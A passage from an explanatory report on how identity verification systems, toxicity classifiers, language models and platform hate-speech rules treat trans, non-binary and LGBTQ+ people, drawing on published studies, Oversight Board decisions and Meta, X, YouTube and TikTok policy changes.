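The study also wasn't designed to measure how people judge a profile whose photo and name suggest different genders, such as that of a bearded person called Rose, which is the case most relevant here. Earlier research had found that people look for a mismatch between photo and name when they try to spot a fake, which is the human version of van der Walt's feature. To protect privacy, Mink's team replaced real names with pseudonyms and asked the profiles' owners to choose ones similar in gender and race to their own names. This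 was sensible, since a careless pseudonym could have made a real profile look fake.

### Commercial identity checks

The largest of these studies of real people tested commercial products for checking identity remotely. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, worked with the US government's General Services Administration. Between August 2023 and April 2024 they recruited 3,991 people, who photographed an identity document and took a selfie with their own phones. Each person did this once for each of five vendors' systems, without learning whether they had passed.

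The researchers counted how often each system rejected a genuine person. They call this a false negative, because the check failed to confirm a true match. For the applicant it is the same mistake as a wrongful flag, since the system has treated a real person as unverified. They gave the vendors animal names:

| Vendor | Genuine people rejected | Groups outside the expected range |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
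| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None, though the system performed badly throughout |

Even the best system rejected about one genuine person in ten. The researchers point out that the alternatives have drawbacks too, such as a trip to an office or a check that relies on a birth date and social security number, which fraudsters can steal. The true failure rates may be higher, because the figures exclude people who gave up partway through. The study also didn't separate rejections caused by bad photos or expired licences from failures to match a face.

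No vendor's rejection rate for women or for men fell outside the expected range. But that range extended 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points either side of the vendor's average, so smaller differences could have gone unnoticed.

Participants could also give their gender as "Other", but the researchers left those results out because too few people had chosen it. This was a reasonable decision. Suppose 30 people had chosen "Other" and a system that rejects 10% of everyone had rejected six of them, or 20%. Even if the true rate for this group were 10%, six or more rejections would happen about 7% of the time. Publishing the figure could have caused false alarm or, if only two people had been rejected, false reassurance. Reliably telling a 20% rejection rate from a 10% one takes about 200 people in each group.

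### Are non-binary people treated as fake?

The claim that verification systems treat non-binary people as fake is a plausible inference, but these studies do not measure how often fake-account detectors reject them. Alowibdi's method counted a gender mismatch as a sign of deception, and in Scheuerman's test, four commercial services could not return any non-binary gender. The studies do not document a platform that combined the two and rejected people as a result.

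This is probably uncommon. Most of the methods in Alharbi's survey don't use gender. They look at who is connected to whom, when accounts were opened, how often they post and whether several accounts write alike. Alowibdi's is the only method the survey lists for finding false profile details. Checking gender would also do little to help a company fight bots, since whoever runs the bots can give each one a matching name and face.

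Some of those other signals could still flag trans and non-binary people for reasons unrelated to gender recognition. Many detectors rely on the assumption that fake accounts struggle to connect with genuine users, so a closeted person's second account may resemble a fake if it has few friends. Other detectors compare details and friend lists between accounts to find clones, which are copies of someone's profile that an attacker uses to approach the victim's friends. If a trans man starts again under a new name, with the same job, home town and friends, his new account would match much of what these detectors check for, particularly if his old account is still open. Both examples are also inferences, and nobody in this research tested them.

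An audit could settle whether a particular platform challenges or locks out non-binary users more often than men and women. It would compare a few hundred non-binary users with a similar group of men and women whose accounts were of the same age and activity, and count how many in each group had been affected. Researchers couldn't use invented non-binary profiles instead, because those profiles would be fake and the platform would be right to remove them.

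## 2023–2025: Language models and reclaimed slurs

Researchers have compared the toxicity scores of tweets by non-binary users and other users, but not how often platforms lock each group out. *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions* (Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2023) grouped Twitter users by the pronouns in their profiles, such as "she/her", "they/them" or the newer "xe/xem". The study sampled 4,051 people across eight pronoun groups, all of whom had tweeted about Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021, and collected roughly the latest 1,000 tweets from each person.

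Users in six of the groups listed "they" or "xe", alone or with other pronouns. These groups had about 3,000 users and 3 million tweets in total. Users in the other two groups listed only "she" or only "he". Pronouns are a rough guide to gender, since some women use "she/they" and a trans man may write "he/him". But users in all eight groups had chosen to display pronouns, so the study wasn't just comparing people who display them with people who don't.

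The team scored every tweet from 0 to 1 with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, using a version its developers had trained to reduce bias against identity terms.

| Pronouns in profile | Tweets scoring above 0.9 | Tweets with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| she | 2.4% | 17.1% |
| he | 2.8% | 17.1% |
| she/they | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| they | 4.1% | 15.4% |
| he/they | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| she/he/they | 4.7% | 14.6% |
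| they/xe | 5.1% | 13.9% |
| he/they/xe | 5.9% | 14.2% |

(Dorn and colleagues also write that every group was below 1%, but their own counts rule that out.)

The team then collected 95,381 replies to a smaller sample of these users. Replies to non-binary groups also scored higher, with a median of 0.0048 for "he/they/xe" against 0.0016 for "he". Both medians are close to zero, so the classifier scored the typical reply as harmless in every group.

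Non-binary users posted about as much as other users but got less attention. The median "he" or "she" user averaged about 2.5 likes per tweet, compared with 1.1 for "he/they/xe" and 1.2 for "they/xe". Users in smaller pronoun groups tended to have fewer followers, which may explain the difference. The study can't show whether Twitter also reduced anyone's reach.

### Three ways to get a high score

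The higher toxicity scores could mean that the classifier made more mistakes on non-binary people's tweets. They could also come from vocabulary, if these users write more about gender and use words that appeared mostly in insults in the classifier's training data. Some of the tweets may also have been hostile, perhaps because people who receive more abuse send more hostile replies.

Swearing doesn't explain the difference in toxicity scores between the groups, because the non-binary groups swore less than the others. Tweets with swearing did score much higher, though. In the "he/they/xe" group, about a quarter of them scored above 0.9, compared with fewer than 3% of tweets without swearing. Dorn and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that their figures suggest no link between swearing and toxicity scores.

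The study can't distinguish between the remaining explanations because nobody read and labelled the tweets. A few published examples are plainly errors, such as a non-binary user's complaint about "ladybug cockroach monsters", which scored 0.998. But the classifier made the same kind of mistake on tweets from the comparison groups, including a user's report of receiving a death threat. The replies are also hard to interpret, because a friend's joke and a stranger's abuse can contain the same slur.

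Dorn and colleagues suspected that Detoxify was misclassifying queer speech, as Perspective had apparently done with drag queens' tweets. Their next study tested this with reclaimed slurs.

### The same sentence from two speakers

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built *QueerReclaimLex*, a set of test sentences, for *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They went back to the 3 million tweets to find ones that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic even though the slur in them didn't seem to be an insult. Replacing the slurs with blanks gave them 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another ___ coworker". They filled each blank in turn with eight words: "queer", "fag", "dyke", "sissy", "femboy", "tranny", "shemale" and "transvestite". They also tried insults aimed at non-binary people, but most didn't fit the templates grammatically.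 The set therefore tests models on how non-binary people talk, but not on the insults used against them in particular.

The team recruited six trans and non-binary annotators through the group Queer in AI and assigned two to each sentence. They labeled whether the sentence would be harmful if the writer belonged to the group the slur targets (an in-group writer) and whether it would be harmful if the writer did not (an out-group writer). They also marked whether the text itself showed that the writer belonged, as the word "us" does in "some of us are actually really dumb".

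The annotators judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful if the writer was in-group and 82.4% harmful if the writer was out-group. Part of that gap comes from their definition of harm. Most of its clauses, including the one on using a slur as an insult, apply only to out-group writers. In-group sentences were more likely to be judged harmful when the writer applied the slur to someone else. Out-group sentences were less likely to be judged harmful when the writer was quoting the slur, discussing it or objecting to it.

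The team then tested five models, all from 2023 or earlier. Two were toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective. The other three were large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can follow written instructions: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's first model. These three got the same definition of harm as the annotators and had to score each post from 0 to 1, under three kinds of prompt:

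1. The plain prompt gave the definition and the post.
2. The identity prompt added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post."
3. The reasoning prompt also gave four worked examples, each with a post, its writer's identity, a score and an explanation.

### What an F1 of 0.24 means

Dorn and colleagues report their results mainly as F1 scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

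Recall is the share of harmful posts that the model flags. F1 is 1 for a perfect model and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall is low.

The main result was that no model scored above 0.24 under any prompt on the 464 posts whose text showed that the writer belonged to the group. These should be the easiest posts to classify correctly.

The score is low partly because very few of these posts were harmful. The published recall figures are all consistent with 15 harmful posts out of 464. With so few, even a modest rate of wrongful flags greatly reduces precision. A model that flagged every post would have an F1 score of 0.06. On posts by out-group writers, most of which are harmful, the same model would score about 0.90, higher than any model in the study. F1 scores for the two groups of writers therefore can't be compared directly.

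The published precision and recall figures give rough error rates for the same 464 posts. Because those figures are rounded, the wrongful-flag rates could be off by up to seven percentage points.

| Model and prompt | F1 | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 0.08 | 48% | 6 of 15 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 18% | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-3.5, plain | 0.10 | 59% | 1 of 15 |
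| GPT-3.5, reasoning | 0.23 | 22% | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 2, plain | 0.11 | 45% | 2 of 15 |
| Llama 2, reasoning | 0.23 | 15% | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral, plain | 0.15 | 28% | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral, reasoning | 0.24 | 5% | 10 of 15 |

(The published precision and recall for GPT-3.5 with reasoning give an F1 of 0.18, so one of its three figures is probably a misprint.)

With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless posts whose writers were clearly talking about themselves or their own group. The reasoning prompt improved F1 only slightly, but it cut wrongful flags by more than half in all three language models. It also caused the models to miss more of the harmful posts, and Mistral missed most of them.

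*Flagged for Being Queer* (Cohen, 2024), a news item from the researchers' university, reported that models were in some cases "right less than 24% of the time", but an F1 score of 0.24 is not the share of posts judged correctly. On the estimates above, Mistral with the reasoning prompt judged about 93% of these posts correctly, while a model that never flagged anything would have been right about 97% of the time.

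The reasoning prompt raised Llama 2's F1 score from 0.31 to 0.53 but lowered Mistral's across all 752 posts with a usable in-group label, including those whose text did not reveal the writer's identity. Only telling the models that the writer was in the group helped less and hardly changed Llama 2's results.

The models also relied more than the annotators did on which slur a post contained. With the plain prompt, the slur alone explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, compared with 5% or less for the human labels. The models' share fell as the prompts gave more context.

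The study has clear limits. Two people judged each sentence, and the team dropped 88 sentences that one rated harmful and the other harmless. Swapping slurs also produced some sentences that nobody would write. The most important limit is that every template came from a tweet Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic. This was a sensible way to collect hard cases, but the error rates can't be applied to reclaimed slurs in general. It also makes the comparison unfair to Detoxify, because the team chose tweets that Detoxify seemed to have misjudged.

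### Ordinary text about LGBTQ+ people

Most posts by or about queer people contain no slur. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested five moderation systems, in versions from about 2024, on more than 560,000 texts, about 29,000 of which concerned LGBT people. Most of the texts were online comments and posts, but the team also included plot summaries of films and television shows, which it counted as harmless if the film or show was rated suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds.

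They measured what they call speech suppression:

Speech suppression = false-positive rate for texts about a group ÷ false-positive rate for all texts

A value of 2 means a system wrongly flags harmless texts about the group twice as often as harmless texts in general. For systems that return scores instead of flags, the team divided the group's median score by the overall median, again using only harmless texts. The table gives the results for LGBT text. The last column covers the template sentences that Dixon's team at Jigsaw wrote in 2017, which are also part of the first column.

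| System | Comments and posts | Plot summaries and AI-related text | Template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (scores) | 0.70 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| Perspective (scores) | 1.58 | 0.93 | 3.60 |
| OpenAI (scores) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 2.26 |
| OpenAI (flags) | 1.35 | 1.64 | 3.59 |
| Meta's Llama Guard (flags) | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Anthropic's Claude (flags) | 0.92 | 1.32 | 0.70 |

Several values are below 1, meaning LGBT text fared better than average in those cases. Text about non-Christian religions did worse than LGBT text on most systems. On comments and posts, every system was harsher on LGBT text than on text about straight people, though Google's was only slightly so. There was no consistent pattern on the other texts. OpenAI's system and Llama Guard were more likely to wrongly flag text about either orientation as sexual content.

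The ratios can mislead without the underlying error rates. OpenAI's ratio of 3.59 on template sentences comes from 79 wrongful flags among about 7,400 harmless LGBT sentences, a rate of only 1.1%. Claude's ratio of 0.92 means that it wrongly flagged LGBT text slightly less often than average, but with the moderation prompt that Anthropic had published, it wrongly flagged a lot of harmless text of every kind. Proebsting and colleagues put Claude's overall rate of wrongful flags at 60% for comments and posts, but the counts in their tables imply about a third.

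Proebsting and colleagues' results are less uniform than those of Hartmann and colleagues, who found that words like "gay" raised the hate score in every service they tested. Both results can be right, because Hartmann's team changed one word and kept the rest of the sentence, while most of Proebsting and colleagues' texts differ in many ways at once. A group's texts may also be calmer or angrier than average. Proebsting and colleagues combined gay, bisexual, trans and non-binary people into one group, so a system that was harsh only on text about trans people could still get an ordinary result.

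### Slang that isn't a slur

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) covers queer slang more broadly, including "slay", "throw shade" and "drag family". Its data set has 3,405 sentences from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, with more than 500 terms. One researcher labelled most of the sentences, and 33 volunteers checked a sample of about 12%, chosen to include many doubtful cases. The public set contains only sentences judged harmless, so any sentence a model flags as harmful is a false positive.

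Two older classifiers wrongly flagged sentences at very different rates. The first, a 2024 classifier that its makers use to filter training text for language models, flagged 7.8%. The second, a 2022 version of BERT built to catch implicit hate, flagged 31.2%. On a separate set of sentences, half of them harmful, the BERT classifier caught 80% of the harmful ones and the 2024 classifier only 29%. Platforms don't necessarily use either classifier, but the usual trade-off between wrongful flags and missed hate applies.

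Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some with other slang scored just as high. One example is "cunty", a compliment in drag slang meaning roughly "fabulously feminine". Veloso and colleagues think the classifiers treat it as the insult it comes from. Drag slang, much of which comes from Black and Latino queer communities, was also at risk.

### The missing speaker

All of these tests share a problem that better software can't fully solve. The same words can be friendly from one person and abusive from another, and a moderation system usually doesn't know who is speaking. Dorn and colleagues acknowledge that a short text often gives no way to tell. People also struggle with this. When the volunteers for SLAyiNG judged whether a sentence's author belonged to the group it named, their agreement with the main annotator was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

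Suppose a platform thinks there is a probability *q* that a writer belongs to the group. Using the QueerReclaimLex labels, the chance that an average post in that set is harmful is:

0.155 × *q* + 0.824 × (1 − *q*)

If the writer has a 50% chance of belonging to the group (*q* = 0.5), the chance that the post is harmful is 49%. If *q* is 0.9, it is 22%. A platform that deletes posts when this chance is above 95% and sends those between 70% and 95% to a reviewer would delete none of these posts on this information alone. It would send a post for review only if it estimated that the writer had less than about a 19% chance of belonging to the group.

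This is a reason not to delete a post for the slur alone. But if *q* is 0.5 and a platform leaves up every post containing one of these slurs, about half of those posts are harmful. The real share may be higher, because these sentences started as tweets by non-binary people, and strangers who use the same slurs are likely to write nastier things around them.

Asking users to state their identity could help moderation software interpret reclaimed slurs, such as "dyke" in a lesbian's Instagram post. But Dorn and colleagues point out that publicly classifying someone as trans or non-binary can harm them, especially if they hide it for their own safety. Even if this information were kept private, the company would have a list that could leak or that a hostile government could demand. People who aren't out would be the least likely to share it, so the software could still misread their posts.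 Homophobic users could also falsely claim to be LGBTQ+.

Software could instead guess a writer's identity from their profile or past posts, but then the company would be making the same sensitive list without asking. When a post says "us", the writer has already included that information, and a system can use it without storing anything about them. This makes the models' failure on those 464 posts harder to excuse.

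Even knowing the speaker's identity wouldn't settle every case. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from LGBTQ+, Black and women's communities to judge posts containing slurs their own communities had reclaimed. On the 100 posts with the anti-gay slur "fag" or "faggot", agreement across the questions was 0.15, again on a scale from chance (0) to perfect (1). For in-group writers in QueerReclaimLex, the comparable figure was 0.80. The two studies used different measures and posts, but the instructions probably also matter. Dorn's team gave annotators a detailed definition of harm, while Chance and colleagues gave no training, to avoid biasing the answers. A platform that hired queer moderators without clear guidance could expect them to disagree often.

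Chance's team also compared the annotators' judgments with Perspective's scores. For the anti-gay slur and the n-word, the scores were closer to the judgments people would give if the writer were an outsider. Dorn and colleagues had similarly concluded in 2024 that language models seem to treat everyone online as an out-group speaker.

### What researchers have tried

Researchers have tested several remedies, and most of them helped on one measure without solving the problem:

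- **Balanced training sentences.** OpenAI trained its moderation system on template sentences similar to Jigsaw's. Proebsting and colleagues found that this had brought wrongful flags on such sentences to almost zero for most groups, but not for LGBT or straight people.
- **Worked examples in the prompt.** These reduced wrongful flags in the 2024 tests by Dorn's team, at the price of more missed harm.
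- **Further training on queer slang.** Veloso and colleagues gave a small language model extra training on their sentences. It became better at predicting queer slang, and its score on a test of anti-LGBTQ+ stereotypes improved. They didn't test whether it also became better at moderation.
- **The author's profile.** MultiPRIDE, a research contest held in early 2026, asked teams to spot reclaimed language in English, Spanish and Italian tweets. According to *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), one track supplied only the tweet and the other also supplied information such as the author's profile description, so the contest was designed to show how much the profile helps. It also covered languages that earlier tests of reclaimed slurs had left out. The entry *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) lists three obstacles: there was little data, reclaimed uses were much rarer in it than other uses, and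 speakers reclaim slurs differently in each language and culture.

Other proposals remain untested. Dorn's team suggests adding more in-group writing to training data and having members of the affected communities check the rules. A platform could also use data it already has about a conversation, such as whether the two people follow each other and whether the person addressed has complained. That would often distinguish banter from abuse without considering anyone's identity, though friends can also abuse each other and a slur in a public post may have no single target.

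Newer systems let a company write its policy in plain language and put it in the prompt. Chance and Chang (2026) tested this approach in *Policy Over Purpose* on 300 posts from the IYKYK data, using four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and four built for moderation. No system reliably agreed with the community's judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed how the models explained their decisions more than the decisions themselves. Definitions help models less than the worked examples Dorn's team used, so the two results don't conflict.

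The models in that audit were about two years old when it appeared in November 2026, and much stronger ones were available by then. Some evidence suggests that newer models understand the vocabulary. In 2025 Veloso's team had OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini judge whether a word such as "mother" or "read" carried its queer meaning in a sentence, and its F1 against human labels was 0.78. The test covered only what the word meant, not whether the sentence was harmful or who had written it.

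## 2023–2026: What platforms' rules on hate allow

Moderation software needs a rule to apply, however well it interprets posts. On 6 January 2025, Meta still prohibited Facebook posts calling gay people mentally ill, and leaving one up counted as missed hate. Meta began allowing such posts the next day, so removing one would then have been a wrongful flag.

Changing a rule also changes the error rates. Suppose users write 1,000 posts that break a platform's rule on hate, and its system removes 600 of them, so the false-negative rate is 40%. The platform then allows 300 of those posts, including 100 that the system used to remove. The system still removes 500 of the 700 posts that break the new rule, so the false-negative rate falls to 29%. But users now see 500 of the hostile posts instead of 400. Judging a platform therefore requires knowing what its rules permit as well as what its detectors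 miss.

### A post the rules banned

In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the blue, pink and white stripes of the transgender flag. The caption included the phrase "curtains that hang themselves", with "spring cleaning" and a heart above it. The user had written "I am a transphobe" in their profile. Language experts later explained that in Polish, "spring cleaning" can also mean getting rid of unwanted people.

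According to the Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, 11 users reported the post 12 times. Meta's software closed ten of the reports without human review. The other two, both filed under the rule on suicide, went to human reviewers, who found nothing wrong. Three users then appealed. The software closed the two appeals about hate speech, and the third, about suicide, went to a reviewer, who also left the post up. People therefore reviewed three of the 15 reports and appeals, none of them about hate speech.

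The first hate report went no further because the software gave the post, which had fewer than 50 reactions, low scores for severity and spread. Meta closed later hate reports as duplicates, because it groups reports about the same post so that reviewers don't reach conflicting decisions. The Board accepted that this is reasonable for a company of Meta's size, but pointed out that a mistake on the first report then carries over to all the others. Grouping can also protect permitted posts from the kind of repeated review that led Meta to remove the trans couple's Instagram photos.

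The human reviewers worked from Meta guidelines that treated an attack on a flag as an attack on an idea or institution, which the rules allow. Meta told the Board that leaving the post up matched "a strict application of our internal guidelines". After the Board took the case, Meta reasoned that ideas cannot hang themselves, so the post must be about people. It removed the post and, because of earlier violations, disabled the account. Meta's *Polish Post Targeting Trans People* describes the post as "left up in error", but the reviewers seem to have followed their instructions, as they had with the couple's photos.

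In January 2024 the Board ruled that the post had clearly broken the rules on both hate speech and suicide. It asked Meta to tell reviewers that a flag can stand for a group of people, and to state publicly that the suicide rule covers encouraging a whole group to kill themselves. It also wanted better classifiers for detecting hate against LGBTQ+ people.

A classifier might still have missed the joke, since the Board's experts didn't think curtains were a recurring code for trans people. The user's profile was much easier to interpret because it included a declaration that they were a transphobe. That alone broke Meta's rules, and the Board thought the software could have used it when scoring the post's severity.

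### Twitter drops a rule and X restores part of it

In 2018, Twitter banned harassing people by deliberately misgendering them (calling them by the wrong gender) or deadnaming them (using a trans person's former name). The Verge found from archived copies of the policy that Twitter removed this line on 8 April 2023. GLAAD was the first to notice. Fortune (2023) reported that Twitter also planned to put warning labels on some tweets that might break its hate rules instead of removing them, as it had before.

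Early in 2024, X brought back a weaker version of Twitter's policy against misgendering, saying it would reduce the visibility of posts that deliberately used the wrong pronouns or a trans person's old name. Under the earlier policy, Twitter could suspend people for intentional misgendering, according to Engadget's *X walks back its misgendering policy after right-wing complaints*. Some users tested the new rule by misgendering well-known trans people, and Tech Policy Press' *X’s Updated Misgendering and Deadnaming Policy Should Concern All Social Media Users* describes how Elon Musk, X's owner, assured them that X wouldn't enforce it.

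Within days, X added the words "where required by local laws". X's *California Terms of Service Report*, a filing to the state, dates the revised policy to 3 March 2024. X's *Abuse and Harassment* page still has that wording, and under it X "must always hear from the target" before it can find a violation. In a place with no such law, the rule gives trans users no protection. However, X's general rules still prohibit attacking people for their gender identity.

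### Meta's changes of 7 January 2025

Meta went further, because it wrote into its policy some hostile statements that users may make. It renamed its Hate Speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and made these changes:

| Statement | Before | Since 7 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gay or trans people are mentally ill or abnormal | Banned as an insult | Allowed |
| Calling trans or non-binary people "it" | Banned | Ban deleted |
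| Trans people don't exist | Banned, in the most serious category | Ban deleted |
| Trans women should be kept out of women's sports | Allowed under unpublished guidance | Allowed in the published rule |
| Trans women should be kept out of women's toilets | Allowed only if an internal policy team approved | Allowed in the published rule |

The second row comes from CNN's *Calling women ‘household objects’ now permitted on Facebook* (2025), and the other rows follow the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025). Gender identity remained a protected characteristic, and Fortune (2025) noted that Meta kept its bans on slurs and on stereotypes with a history of intimidation, such as blackface.

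Meta also deleted a sentence saying that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote violence offline. Schneider (2025) compared the two versions in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, written for a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, and found that Meta had removed every mention of offline violence resulting from hate speech.

Meta lets users call people mentally ill only on the basis of "gender or sexual orientation". Users still can't say this about followers of a religion, although people argue about religion too. The permission covers taunts about gay people as well as arguments about health care. Meta's defenders could reply that there is a real dispute about whether being trans is a medical matter and no comparable one about being Catholic, but the permission isn't limited to that dispute.

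### Meta's reasons

Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, wrote that the old rules restricted common topics of political debate, such as immigration and gender. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) quotes his view that people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. The policy cites political and religious debate, and the casual use of words like "weird", as reasons for allowing allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation.

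Meta also pointed to mistakes in its moderation. Zuckerberg gave a hypothetical example, saying that if its systems wrongly censored "just one percent of posts", that would affect millions of people. Kaplan estimated in his announcement that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. His estimate covered removals under every kind of rule, so it doesn't show how often Meta had wrongly removed arguments about gender.

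Zuckerberg's plan to wait for users to report less severe violations should reduce wrongful flags on reclaimed slurs. Allowing people to call gay users mentally ill does not help a lesbian whose post Meta removed because it contained "dyke". EFF condemned the new permissions but welcomed, in theory, less automated flagging and more staff to review appeals. FIRE, a US free-speech group, called the narrower rules promising and thought the change to automated flagging would make them more effective.

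Jenni Olson, who runs GLAAD's social media programme, told the Bay Area Reporter that beyond extreme content Meta was "basically going to not moderate". This overstates the change, because users can still report posts. But the Polish post stayed up despite 12 reports, so relying on reports works only if Meta gets better at handling them.

Supporters of looser rules argue that many posts that platforms call hateful are claims about sex. A British contributor to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* wrote that a person can point out someone's biological sex without hatred, and that removing such posts suppresses fact. People who believe sex should decide who enters a women's race can't easily make their case without saying a trans woman is male, so a strict rule on misgendering would limit one side of a political argument.

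Olson replied in Axios that Meta had added to its policy against hate speech a statement that people may describe LGBT people as abnormal and mentally ill, which she called "a complete break with best practices". Her objection is strongest on this point, since people can argue about sports or toilets without calling anyone ill. It is weaker against the changes on exclusion, because Meta had already allowed most of that speech under guidance that wasn't public.

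### YouTube and TikTok

In early 2025, YouTube removed gender identity and expression from the list of protected characteristics in its hate speech policy, a change the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported on 3 April. GLAAD's *2026 Social Media Safety Index* (2026) found that YouTube had also dropped an explicit exception for LGBTQ people who use slurs about themselves. These changes could lead moderators to leave up more attacks on trans people and remove more posts that use reclaimed slurs. GLAAD compared the published wording of the policies, so its findings don't show whether YouTube's moderators now decide differently.

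TikTok has the strictest rules of the four companies. It bans deliberate misgendering and deadnaming, and in 2025 it strengthened its guidelines on misinformation and AI-generated content.

| | Misgendering | Hate rule names gender identity | Promotion of conversion therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Less visible, only where local law requires it and the target complains | Yes | No ban |
| Meta | Banned against private individuals, but adults must report it themselves | Yes | Banned, but moderators need extra context to act |
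| YouTube | No explicit rule | Not since 2025 | No ban |
| TikTok | Banned | Yes | Banned |

Conversion therapy means attempts to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, and its promoters often treat being gay or trans as something to cure. Meta's rules let users say that gay people are mentally ill but not advertise conversion therapy. The distinction makes some sense, because an advert can lead a teenager to a harmful practice more directly than an insult can. Of the four platforms, GLAAD criticises only Meta for expressly allowing claims of mental illness, though the other three may not always remove them.

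### How GLAAD scores the platforms

GLAAD has published its index since 2021 and scored individual platforms since 2022. The 2026 edition gave these results out of 100:

| Platform | 2026 score | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 56 | 0 |
| Instagram | 41 | −4 |
| Facebook | 40 | −5 |
| Threads | 39 | −1 |
| YouTube | 30 | −11 |
| X | 29 | −1 |

The score is the average of 14 indicators, which GLAAD adapted from a scorecard by Ranking Digital Rights, a research group. GLAAD splits each indicator into elements and gives full, partial or no credit for each, based on the company's public English-language policies for the US. Some indicators concern hate, misgendering and conversion therapy. Others cover whether profiles have a field for pronouns, whether advertisers can target people by sexual orientation, and whether the company publishes how many LGBTQ employees it has. Two concern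 wrongful removals, so a platform can't score well by deleting everything that looks hostile.

The index doesn't measure error rates. GLAAD leaves enforcement out of the scores, saying it is too difficult to assess, partly because companies publish so little about it. X, for example, has published no enforcement data for 2025. A platform with excellent rules and poor detectors could therefore score higher than one with weak rules and good detectors. Meta received partial credit for a March 2023 document promising to protect trans people from claims about their gender identity, although GLAAD thinks moderators probably no longer apply it.

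YouTube's 11-point fall also has little to do with the change to its hate policy, which GLAAD had already covered the year before. Google had full credit in 2025 for restricting how advertisers target people. GLAAD then clarified what full credit requires, and YouTube lost points on that indicator without weakening its rule. It also lost points because Google stopped publishing figures on its LGBTQ staff. If the 14 indicators count equally, each is worth about seven points, so these two losses could account for the fall.

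Besides scoring platforms, GLAAD surveyed more than 7,000 Meta users in 86 countries in 2025 with the campaign groups UltraViolet and All Out. About 92% felt less protected from harmful content since the January changes, and 77% felt less safe expressing themselves. Most respondents were women and LGBTQ people, and campaigners ran the survey, so it measures these users' worry rather than any increase in hate. Several of the companies that GLAAD rates also sponsor it. GLAAD says it keeps its fundraising separate from its advocacy, and the low scores show no sign of favourable treatment.

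### Two videos and a divided Board

The Oversight Board first ruled on Meta's new rules on 23 April 2025, in a group of 11 decisions. Two of the decisions concerned videos that an influential anti-trans account had posted in the US in 2024. Kayyali (2025), in *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass*, identifies the account as Libs of TikTok.

In the Facebook video, a woman confronts a trans woman in a university's women's toilets. The caption calls the trans woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". The video had about 43,000 views, and nine users reported it. The Instagram video shows a trans girl winning a state-level track race while some spectators disapprove. The caption names the athlete, who was under 18, and calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". It had about 140,000 views and one report. Meta left both videos up.

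The whole Board agreed that neither post broke the new Hateful Conduct policy. Members disagreed over the old policy, over whether the athlete was a public figure, and over human rights law.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Did the captions deny that trans people exist, which Meta banned until January 2025? | No, they rejected two people's gender identities | Yes, they treated being trans as a delusion |
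| Did the posts call for exclusion? | No, neither asked for anyone to be removed or disqualified | Yes, that was their clear purpose in context |
| Had the athlete chosen to be a public figure? | Yes, by competing at state level after earlier media coverage | No, the coverage came from her gender identity, which she didn't control |
| Did the posts make violence or discrimination likely? | No | Yes, given rising violence and the account's record |

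Meta's separate policy on bullying bans misgendering a private person, and Meta admitted that the video of the athlete would have broken that policy if she hadn't been a "voluntary public figure". Meta classed her as one because of an interview she had given to a school newspaper the year before. The Board found the interview insufficient, but the majority still classed her as a voluntary public figure because she had chosen to enter the championship. The minority objected that, under this reasoning, a child dragged into a political fight loses protection because of attention that other people caused.

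The trans woman in the toilets was a private adult, so Meta's bullying policy required her to report the video herself. Nine other people had reported it, but their reports didn't meet this requirement. Meta told the Board that the caption would have violated the policy if she had complained. Meta requires self-reporting because outsiders can't always tell whether someone feels harassed, and it could otherwise end up removing banter between friends. The requirement puts the burden on the target, who has to find the video and watch it.

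Meta also told the Board that removing "indirect, implicit, or ambiguous attacks" would interfere with discussion of ideas. Some posts that researchers count as misses in audits of implicit hate are therefore ones Meta has chosen to leave up. The Board's members disagreed about two short captions. The minority thought Meta had missed hate in both under its old rules, while the majority thought it had made no mistake.

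The majority thought that suppressing prejudiced views that fall short of incitement would drive people to places where they meet only those who agree with them. Some of its members added that Meta was free to adopt a stricter rule on misgendering, though human rights law didn't require one. GLAAD objected that the majority acknowledged the misgendering of identifiable people but still called it public debate. Both positions are easier to hold about the policy questions than about the athlete, who is a child. The audience could have debated whether trans girls should compete against other girls without learning her name.

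### Meta's response

The Board criticised Meta for announcing the January changes hastily, without showing that it had studied their effect on human rights. It made four recommendations:

1. Meta should identify how the changes may harm LGBTQ+ people, act to prevent it, and report every six months.
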